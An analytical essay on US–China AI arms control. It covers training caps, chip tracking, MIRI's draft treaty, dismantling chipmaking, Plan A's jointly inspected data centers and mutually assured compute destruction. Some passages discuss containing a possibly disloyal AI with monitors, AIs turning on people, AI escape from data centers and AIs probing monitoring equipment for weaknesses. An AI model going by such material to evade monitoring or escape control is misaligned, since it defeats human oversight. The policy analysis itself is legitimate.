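Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI treaties altogether. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, they say it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, and the contest as one over its industrial inputs, namely "compute, fabs, talent, energy". A quota on training would leave that contest running. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument.)

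They think China favors limits partly because it plans to cheat. American law would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. They also think that slowing everyone down helps whoever is behind. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

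Dodge and Hochberg are right about the inputs, which are why an equal quota can hide an unequal deal, but it is less clear that no limit could work. They say that inspections and ceilings cannot apply to the hours chips spend computing, but the denial they recommend also requires governments to know where chips are and who is using them. They admit that this tracking is going badly. They cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They base their prediction that China will cheat on its trade record and on comparisons with Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union, and they do not estimate how large a violation could grow before others noticed.

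In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a narrower criticism of AI 2040, the scenario that contains Plan A, the joint-inspection proposal. According to Friedman, its authors individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

Friedman objects that inspection does not settle who keeps the lead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Monitoring can detect violations, but it cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the rules as relative power changes. This is much the same as Powell's commitment problem.

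Friedman still thinks some cooperation is worthwhile, starting with crisis hotlines, limited access to declared civilian data centers and concessions that either side can reverse. In Powell's terms, small, reversible steps are easier to agree on because none shifts power much.

Others want the United States to lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter chip controls so that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It argues that a large lead would increase safety as well as power, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects a lead in compute to widen by itself, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms.

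Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the controls it recommends. That does not make its argument wrong, and the point about close races has some independent support. But Anthropic also says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, which is doubtful for a training cap. A Chinese government two years behind would have more reason to want American training to stop, but also more reason to fear what the United States could do by restarting it.

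For now, a large lead in total chips may give the United States only a small lead in time. CSIS thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the leading American ones. China would not need parity in total chips, just as nuclear deterrence does not require equal arsenals. CSIS expects matching the American laboratories to become much harder if a single training run comes to need millions of chips.

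### When relative gains block cooperation

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991), one of the best-known replies to Waltz and Grieco, argues that states worry about relative gains because of their circumstances, not because they like being ahead. If a rival can use force without too much harm to itself, it can turn its larger gain against the state that gained less, and unequal deals fail. The same states with the same goals can accept unequal gains when using force would be too harmful. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) adds that whenever states divide something, one side's larger share is the other's smaller one, so labeling the gains absolute or relative explains little. On this view, k in Grieco's formula should be close to zero for an advantage that a rival cannot use.

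Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors. They matter much less with more than two actors, or when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma (where each side does best by defecting, whatever the other does).

The first exception is little reassurance here, because AI training is close to a contest between two states. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage over chip supply, but none is a serious rival for the lead in AI.

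The second exception is more promising. If an AI race could end in disaster for everyone, each state might prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state can pause, or it can race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. A mutual pause becomes stable when the cost of losing control is high enough, and the required cost is lower if winning the race brings a smaller advantage. This supports Powell's reply, since a state has less to fear from pausing if its rival could do less with a lead.

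Some of the results count against the assumption that equal breakout times would make a cap safe. Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, because each has a good chance of winning by cutting corners. When one is further ahead, the leader sometimes pauses while the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake it, so the slower state may be more tempted to cheat. But the gap in this model combines computing power, research progress and GDP, so it is only a rough proxy for a difference in breakout times.

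### A lead of weeks and a lead of a year

Powell's 2006 condition gives a rough way to compare leads of different lengths. Suppose again that a rupture would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, so that a shift in power has to exceed 25 percentage points to prevent agreement. Suppose also that a year's lead would raise the holder's chance of getting its way by 30 points, and a four-week lead by 3. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured them. The year's lead would then prevent agreement. The four-week lead would do so only if a rupture would destroy less than about 3% of what is at stake. If a rupture would destroy half or more, no lead could prevent agreement, because the shift would have to exceed 100 points.

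If war were the only way to exploit a lead, the cost would probably be near the upper end of that range. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a better AI model would not make the cost of war between them acceptable unless it could, for example, locate the other side's missile submarines or disable its command systems. Hacking a rival's infrastructure, sabotaging its data centers or developing better weapons would have a much lower cost. The case for refusing an unequal cap is strongest if a lead in AI makes such coercion effective.

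A state also needs time to use its lead. Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new military AI capability within weeks of developing it. A four-week lead could therefore end before the state gained much from it, while a year's lead would leave months to exploit it.

This comparison would change if AI took over most AI research. Models might then improve as much in a month as they now do in a year, and the first state to finish a forbidden training run could use the new model to extend its lead. A gap of a few weeks in breakout time might be reason enough to refuse a cap. The gap would matter less if a rival stole the new model, because the lead would shrink.

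In the example of the 10²⁷ FLOP run, State A finishes about four months before State B, a lead that falls between the two cases. Whether a lead of that size outweighs an equal quota depends mostly on how fast models would be improving when one side broke out, which neither side could know when it signed.

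## The case for capping chips and factories as well as training

One answer to unequal breakout times is for the treaty to also limit the chips a state may own and the factories it could use to make more.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares hardware limits, chip tracking and legal controls such as production quotas to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to fall if one is missing. It notes that regulatory proposals often mention thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed, roughly 100,000 H100s running at full speed, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours. Hardware limits therefore have to be fairly tight to slow a breakout by much.

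### The training limits in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a full treaty of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They believe developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that this could cause human extinction. They want a halt that might last decades.

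Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in Miotti's draft. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to submit its code and data in advance, and a run can start only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist, many of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It also closes the gap in Miotti's definition of a FLOP by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

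Scher and colleagues write that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". They set the ban a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today would produce a model about as good as one that took 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, so the margin has already gone. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, still gives the original thresholds.

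The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training as well. If progress continued at the same rate for five years, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 now, and inspectors would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an office.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Article V covers the existing stock. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) has to be kept at a site that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centers can stay where they are, but smaller clusters would often have to move to a shared site, and their owners would use them remotely.

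Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size takes to reach the training thresholds. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half a chip's top speed, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
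| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips would therefore need two years to reach the ban's threshold. But a government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips could pass it in an afternoon. This might not matter much, because Scher and colleagues set the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same site about four months.

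So the draft mainly makes a breakout that uses declared chips easier to see and stop, and does little to slow it. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason to gather the chips at a few known sites, which other states can more easily watch and disable. Article XII would authorize them to do so, with sabotage or military force as a last resort.

The draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest. Under the appendix's timeline, inspectors would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100.

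Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding, despite some critics' objection that new ones will soon outnumber them. They say the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the total. If 100,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model, they will still be enough after the world has made another 10 million.

### Watching the factories

Article VI extends monitoring to production. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory that etches it, through packaging, testing and assembly, to a declared data center, and would also monitor the plants that make its fast memory. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

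MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because so few companies can do the hardest steps. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of fast memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, says each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain.

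Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have much more high-speed memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Ordinary electronics production could therefore continue.

This argument is stronger for TSMC and ASML than for China's own chip industry, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is emerging. China would not be starting from nothing, so the estimate of a decade may be too long for it. The best-known bottlenecks are also in countries friendly to the United States, so Washington would find them easy to monitor. It would worry more about Chinese plants, because it knows less about them and inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter.

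Under the article's seventh paragraph, the agreement's Executive Council could limit the world's annual output of AI chips so that no state can build up enough spare capacity for a rapid breakout. The limit would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly.

This power is weaker than it looks. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country could block a limit that would slow its own expansion. Even without expansion, factories would still make chips to replace old ones. If chips last five years, a world stock of 10 million needs about 167,000 replacements a month, and a state that broke out could divert its own plants' output.

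### Why the draft does not destroy the chips

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which states would shut down chip production and destroy existing chips. A state that broke out would then have to rebuild the industry first, which they think might take a decade or more and would be conspicuous. They rejected this version because they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so a longer breakout time does not clearly justify shutting off all AI chips. Chips would have to be switched off at any site whose work inspectors could not check well enough.

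Scher and colleagues are more cautious about states that leave openly. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the departing state has to disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. They acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

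Stronger proposals include switches that would let each of the two governments permanently shut off the other's clusters, and chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. If these locks worked and owners could not remove them, they would lengthen breakout time without destroying anything. But they would also let a rival disable a country's commercial AI services during an unrelated dispute, so both governments would probably be reluctant to accept them.

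### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal written shortly before the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit works back from a breakout time to set its limits, as the JCPOA did for Iran. It would choose the permitted models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI. It defines dangerous AI as a system that can improve itself without human help, or one that makes biological attacks on people possible.

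The proposal looks at time because AI helps to build its successors. If each new model speeds up research, going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at the 80% mark might be harmless itself and still leave inspectors too little time to catch someone using it to go further. The relationship is roughly:

breakout time = work left from the best permitted model / speed at which the permitted chips allow a team to do it

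A treaty could therefore allow more chips if it permitted only less capable models. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and some number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. That would be true if starting from Fable 5.0 left twice as much work to do and doubling the chips doubled the speed of that work. Nobody has measured either, and progress also depends on researchers' time and ideas, so doubling the chips might well less than double the speed.

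The authority could also tighten the limits during the pause. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority could order developers to delete their best permitted model and fall back to a weaker one. If someone released a model above the limit for anyone to download, the authority could not recall it, so it would cut the number of chips each organization may hold.

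Most of the proposal's numbers are judgments. Its author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, a figure he or she calls somewhat arbitrary, and aims for two to three years because any estimate could be badly wrong. If a pause designed to give three years gives only one, that is tolerable, but a pause designed to give one year might give only four months. The belief that the best models are one to two years from full self-improvement is also the author's own judgment, and the advice to delete at least GPT-6, Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1 is a "gut instinct".

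Even if those judgments are right, deleting models would probably not reach the target by itself. The proposal puts the best downloadable models, which nobody can delete, six to eight months behind the leading ones. Starting from those models would lengthen the one to two years to roughly a year and a half to two years and eight months at the current pace, or somewhat more if losing the deleted models' help slowed researchers. The rest of the added time would have to come from fewer chips.

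Chips are also easier to check than models. A developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives, but a warehouse of 100,000 chips is harder to hide and useless without power. If one side suspected that the other had kept its best model, it would have to assume the shorter breakout time.

Two governments would also have trouble agreeing to lower the limits quickly, because the one with the better model or more chips would lose more. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China accept it.

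### Dismantling chip production

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger goes further and proposes getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them under an international agreement. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also watch former industry employees to make sure none of them started again in secret.

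Krueger thinks this plan would avoid a choice between letting dangerous AI spread and putting everyone under surveillance. If AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments will have to monitor ever smaller computers to control it. The hardware is still concentrated enough to remove, but the plan becomes less effective as chips and chipmaking skills spread and downloadable models improve.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, proposed a similar deal in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy a large part of their AI chips, the chip factories, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and disperse the teams that know how to run them. The commenter expected that if the pause collapsed, states would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again, which would leave time to revive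 the deal. Another participant preferred heavy restrictions on chip supply with some algorithmic progress, and thought these might provide 15 to 30 years. These are guesses, but most estimates of the time needed to rebuild the industry are about a decade or more, compared with the weeks or months that a state with a large stock of chips needs to break out.

Civilians would lose much more than under MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models. Krueger argues that consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. But many people and companies now rely on AI services, and some scientists use the same chips for weather and physics simulations. Investors would also lose money. The commenter expected a huge stock market crash, and guessed that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large. Scher and colleagues acknowledge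 that MIRI's draft has drawbacks too, including forgone benefits from better AI and the loss of America's technological lead.

If inspectors could not monitor factories well enough, MIRI's fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips. That would cost less at first than destroying existing chips, but services would shrink as those chips wore out. Someone would still have to check that the remaining factories were making only other kinds of chip.

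### The smaller the legal stock, the more a hidden one is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2040*, objected to the proposal to dismantle the supply chain on the grounds that destroying legal chips does not destroy hidden ones. Under Plan A, where legal computing power is vast, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage, but it might gain a great deal after a shutdown of chip supply.

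Kokotajlo imagined the world in 2040, after a shutdown in about 2030. In this scenario, the economy has recovered, but talks on restarting AI safely have stalled. A covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. Superintelligence would likely follow within a few more years. Kokotajlo did not think the scenario settled the matter, and said the dismantling proposal might be as good as Plan A or better.

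Suppose one state uses 100,000 hidden chips to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed used in the earlier breakout examples, the run would take about nine and a half months, regardless of how the treaty limits other chips. But the size of the legal chip stock would determine how quickly a rival could match it.

| Rival's legal chips | Hidden chips as a share of the rival's | Time for the rival to match the run |
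|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 100% | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 1,000% | about 8 years |

A hidden stock of this size is plausible. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. American sales records would not show where those chips are, though Chinese officials may know. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?*, compare eight proposals for enforcing a pause and treat finding hidden capacity as the problem that decides whether one can work.

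The seriousness of the objection depends on what a government fears most. If it fears superintelligence itself, the absolute number of hidden chips matters, as Scher and colleagues argue, and a large legal stock elsewhere would not help, because matching a dangerous run in three days would only produce a second dangerous model. If it mainly fears that its rival will pull ahead, the ratio of hidden to legal chips matters, and destroying its own legal chips makes a hidden stock more threatening. Washington and Beijing probably have both fears to some degree.

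The commenter who proposed dismantling replied that states that had blown up their own chip machines would be seriously afraid of AI and might not want a covert project. The commenter gave spies a better than 70% chance of finding one, and thought other states would then probably bomb it. The commenter added that hidden chips would wear out with no replacements available. If they failed at a steady rate, with an average life of five years, only about 13,500 of the 100,000 would survive to the end of Kokotajlo's decade. A state could store spares or use its chips lightly, but this would slow its project.

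A covert model would also have fewer resources to use in a world without big data centers and robots. Under Plan A, the legal stock of both would be much larger, and the model might help its owner plan to seize part of it. The researcher Tom Davidson compares this stock to dry tinder.

Wear and scarcity are good reasons to think a hidden stock would lose value over time. The claim that neither government would want one is much weaker. As another participant pointed out, a government that thinks AI is very dangerous will ask for a lower cap, but may still gain by secretly going a little above it. The 70% chance of discovery is also only a guess, and even if correct, it leaves a sizable chance that a rival finds out too late.

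The objection therefore seems strong for states that fear each other more than AI during the most dangerous period, just after dismantling. Hidden chips would still be new, and no state would have enough legal computing capacity to respond. The objection applies less to MIRI's draft, which leaves large fleets of legal chips in monitored sites. Those fleets shorten breakout time, but they would also let the other side respond.

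### Equal stocks and unequal factories

If two states have equal chip stocks, the one with better factories still has an advantage, as the earlier breakout examples showed. Suppose State A and State B each have a million H100-equivalents, and A's factories make another 200,000 a month while B has no factories. The difference is small for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take A 27 days and B 29, but a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take A about 6 months and B about 9.5. A could also replace chips that failed, while B's stock would shrink.

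MIRI's draft would probably preserve a gap of this kind. Sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, so China could buy chips for its monitored sites, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join the agreement, build factories, leave, and go on producing chips for many years.

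That is a sensible precaution, but it would favor the side that already has access to the best factories. Washington could veto Chinese purchases of ASML's machines, while the draft's research rules would restrict work on better chips and manufacturing methods, including Chinese substitutes for those machines. Beijing would have a veto too, but the United States and its partners need much less from Chinese toolmakers. The production limit in Article VI would not correct this, because it caps the world's total output without dividing it between states.

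Separate production quotas for each state could narrow the gap while both obeyed them, but a state that broke out would ignore its quota and run its factories at full capacity. To close the gap, the treaty would have to limit the factories themselves. Dismantling them would come closest to closing it, but the engineers would keep much of their knowledge, and the countries that had built the old factories would probably be the first to rebuild.

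## The case for building more compute under joint inspection

The United States and China could also let the number of chips grow, but agree on where to keep them and how to use them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, recommends this in *AI 2040: Plan A* (reported in Axios, *First look*, July 9, 2026). The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race to build superintelligence ends in disaster. *Plan A* is also a year-by-year story, but it describes what the group thinks should happen. In the story, the American government takes the group's advice, China agrees to a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

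On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gave its four principles: slow AI research down, make it public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the build-up reversible. He has reconsidered the order of events, and told Lawfare in August that serious domestic regulation should probably come before the deal, because China would be more likely to accept rules that the United States already followed.

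### Where the chips would go

Plan A's inspectors would track chips much as MIRI's would. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centers that use a power plant's worth of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records, and the plan estimates that they would find 98.5% of the total.

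The chips would then go to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where auditors from the other country could see what they were doing. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop, and he has recommended grants to groups working on it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center. Phones and laptops would be exempt. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, and that hundreds of weaker chips are a poor substitute because of delays and memory limits.

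Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training and selling models at these sites, under a capability limit that both governments raised at the same rate. The sites would grow enormously under this plan, unlike under MIRI's draft. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, quotes its figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The world's computing power would grow about fivefold each year between 2030 and 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and another 100-fold by 2040.

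### Why the plan holds back algorithms and not chips

Plan A would steer developers toward improving their models with more compute instead of better algorithms, because chips stay where their owners put them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply by the plan's proponents to a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, explains that algorithms easily leak to covert projects and that nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories once someone has discovered it.

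Suppose 1% of the world's chips are hidden when the deal starts, and the legal sites then become 100 times more capable. The effect on a covert project depends on how they do it:

| How the legal sites improve | Covert project's own improvement | Covert project compared with the legal sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many chips | none | 0.01% |
| Algorithms 100 times as efficient, which leak | 100-fold | 1% |
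| Algorithms 100 times as efficient, which stay secret | none | 0.01% |

Adding chips at the legal sites leaves the covert project far behind its rivals and no closer to superintelligence. But if better algorithms leak, the project keeps pace with its rivals and gets much closer to a dangerous model. As long as algorithms improve slowly, then, the plan addresses both fears about hidden chips: that they might produce superintelligence and that they might put a rival ahead.

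Plan A would also make companies publish their research. Published methods could help a covert project, but Plan A argues that companies would look for fewer new algorithms if they could not keep them secret and profit from them, and it counts this as a benefit. It would still ban the release of model parameters. These would help a covert project more than published methods would, because removing the safety training from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one.

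This is only a partial answer, because a consortium of governments would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use, but a covert project could use them anyway. How much the plan would help depends on how much research would stop once it was no longer profitable. Universities, for example, publish their discoveries without expecting to profit from them.

Even with these limits, the authors don't expect the deal to keep covert projects harmless forever, because they calculate that one with the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten gives two other reasons not to wait too long: arms agreements tend to collapse, and chips and algorithms will eventually improve so much that a university's computers could train a dangerous model.

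### The pause from 2035 to 2040

Under Plan A, AI capabilities improve quickly in the early 2030s and then pause in the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts in every field. Companies keep adding computing power during the pause, but more slowly, at about 25% to 100% a year.

During the pause, developers would run these expert-level models in huge numbers and have them work on alignment, the problem of making smarter AI do what people want. Developers would not need to trust the models completely, because the data centers would be secure enough to contain a disloyal model at that level, other AIs would monitor its actions, and people would review anything suspicious. In the story, AIs trustworthy enough to build superintelligence are ready by 2040. If they were not, the pause could continue under Plan A.

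Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he was not sure a decade would be enough. He put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopted the plan, and thought AIs would more likely than not turn on people if development continued under current conditions.

During the pause, the world economy would roughly double each year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. The rest would live well on a government dividend whose value would depend on the amount of computing power.

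### A larger stock makes a faster race

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to help it study the fire. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. The tinder is latent compute, the computing power that companies have installed but are not allowed to use for this research. Plan A would create far more latent compute than any other proposal considered so far.

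The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In general:

speed-up ≈ (growth in compute)^0.7

If the deal collapsed in 2033, with 100 times the compute of 2030, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster than in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040, with 10,000 times the compute of 2030, it would be about 600 times faster and take a day or less.

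The figure for 2040 is probably too extreme. Some experiments have to finish before researchers can plan the next ones, and adding chips does not always make them finish sooner. But even if ten times the compute only doubled the speed, a one-year explosion would take about three weeks in 2040. The effect on a single training run is easier to calculate. State A in the earlier example needed 14 days for 10²⁷ FLOP, and with 100 times as many chips it would need about three and a half hours.

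A state that left the deal could also start using all the forbidden algorithms at once, which would add to the danger. The number of companies and countries able to start an intelligence explosion would grow throughout the 2030s. Davidson thinks all this would make the pause unstable. A single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to start first. If the deal collapsed, the resulting race would be faster and more dangerous than if the pause had never happened.

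How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster would hardly make things worse. But by default, AI researchers might have too little compute for an explosion, and the risk of extinction might be only 10%. In that case, Plan A could cause an explosion by supplying the missing compute. Its authors may worry less about this than Davidson does partly because Kokotajlo, at least, thinks the default is very dangerous.

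### Mutually assured compute destruction

The authors knew about the problem because Davidson had raised it when commenting on a draft. Kokotajlo conceded in the Rodriguez and Cox interview that if the deal broke down, states would race faster, with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. By the plan's figures, it would be 100 times by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. If the deal collapsed, he would want everyone returned roughly to where they were before it, which means destroying the data centers built since.

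The plan's method, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), is close to an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) for deterring bids for AI dominance through sabotage. As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also work only while they received encrypted messages from the other country. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centers, and the United States could do the same to China.

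Chip factories and robots would be located in special economic zones, where they would be as exposed to a rival as the data centers. Otherwise a state that lost its data centers could quickly build more. But each country would also keep a reserve in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, with as much computing power as it had before the deal.

If this worked, a state would gain very little from a breakout, however short its breakout time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes MACD as Plan A's answer to the dry-tinder objection. It also quotes Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who likes that everyone would lose their compute if it were triggered. He prefers this to letting a few powerful states cut off their enemies while exempting themselves. Another reader could not imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese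 data centers, especially if Canada's main attraction was being an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this would be especially hard if the economics worked out.

### Whether MACD would work in time

Davidson doubts that inspectors would reliably notice a violation within hours, and by 2040 a delay of a few days might be too long. The explosion could already be over, or the guilty state could have copied its new model and algorithms to a safe place before it lost its data centers. The state might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but admits this would be tricky because the people improving the equipment need to look for the same weaknesses.

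The data centers Alexander describes would partly address the worry about copying. Their outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's parameters would take decades, and guards would search everyone who entered or left for storage devices. But these measures are meant to stop an AI from escaping, and a government that owned the site and had prepared for months would have more ways around them.

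The guilty state could also try to save its chips. It might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, fly in troops to defend the buildings, and prepare to attack its rival's data centers as soon as the rival noticed. Davidson proposes keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centers.

This becomes harder with more than two leading powers. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centers within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centers within Chinese reach, and China might join Europe instead.

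### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson's biggest worry is that a government able to destroy its rival's data centers would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Under MACD, the same fear of retaliation discourages a government from punishing a rival that cheats. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Enforcing the deal would immediately and certainly harm Chinese citizens and companies.

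Suppose, as a rough calculation, that China would lose half of everything it has if it resorted to enforcement. If enforcement removed the danger completely, it would be worthwhile only if China thought that doing nothing carried more than a 50% chance of losing everything. If the United States had already copied its model elsewhere, so that enforcement only halved the danger, China would have to put that chance above 67%.

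Half may not be an exaggeration, because the robots and factories in the special economic zones would by then make up most of the physical economy. In America, the government dividend would shrink along with the computing power behind it, at a time when almost nobody had a job. Davidson expects far more pressure against destroying most of the economy than against export controls on chips, which Nvidia has already lobbied against successfully. Presidents would also change over the decade, and public support for the pause might fade.

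Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable but a false alarm disastrous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the only sign of forbidden training might be unusual power use or a faulty monitor. Governments would also be giving AI the power to wreck both economies before they trust it to build its own successors.

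### Who would be ahead after a collapse

Plan A would greatly reduce the American lead. Davidson quotes these shares of the world's computing power from the scenario:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040, with the deal in force | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After MACD, with only cold storage left | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the deal collapsed and nobody used MACD, China would enter the race with more than half as much compute as the United States, up from a tenth before the deal. It would also know all the published algorithms. Davidson thinks China might well win such a race because it is stronger in industry, and he fears that its victory would produce a single global dictator. He does not consider this a decisive objection, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the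 risk of such a dictatorship.

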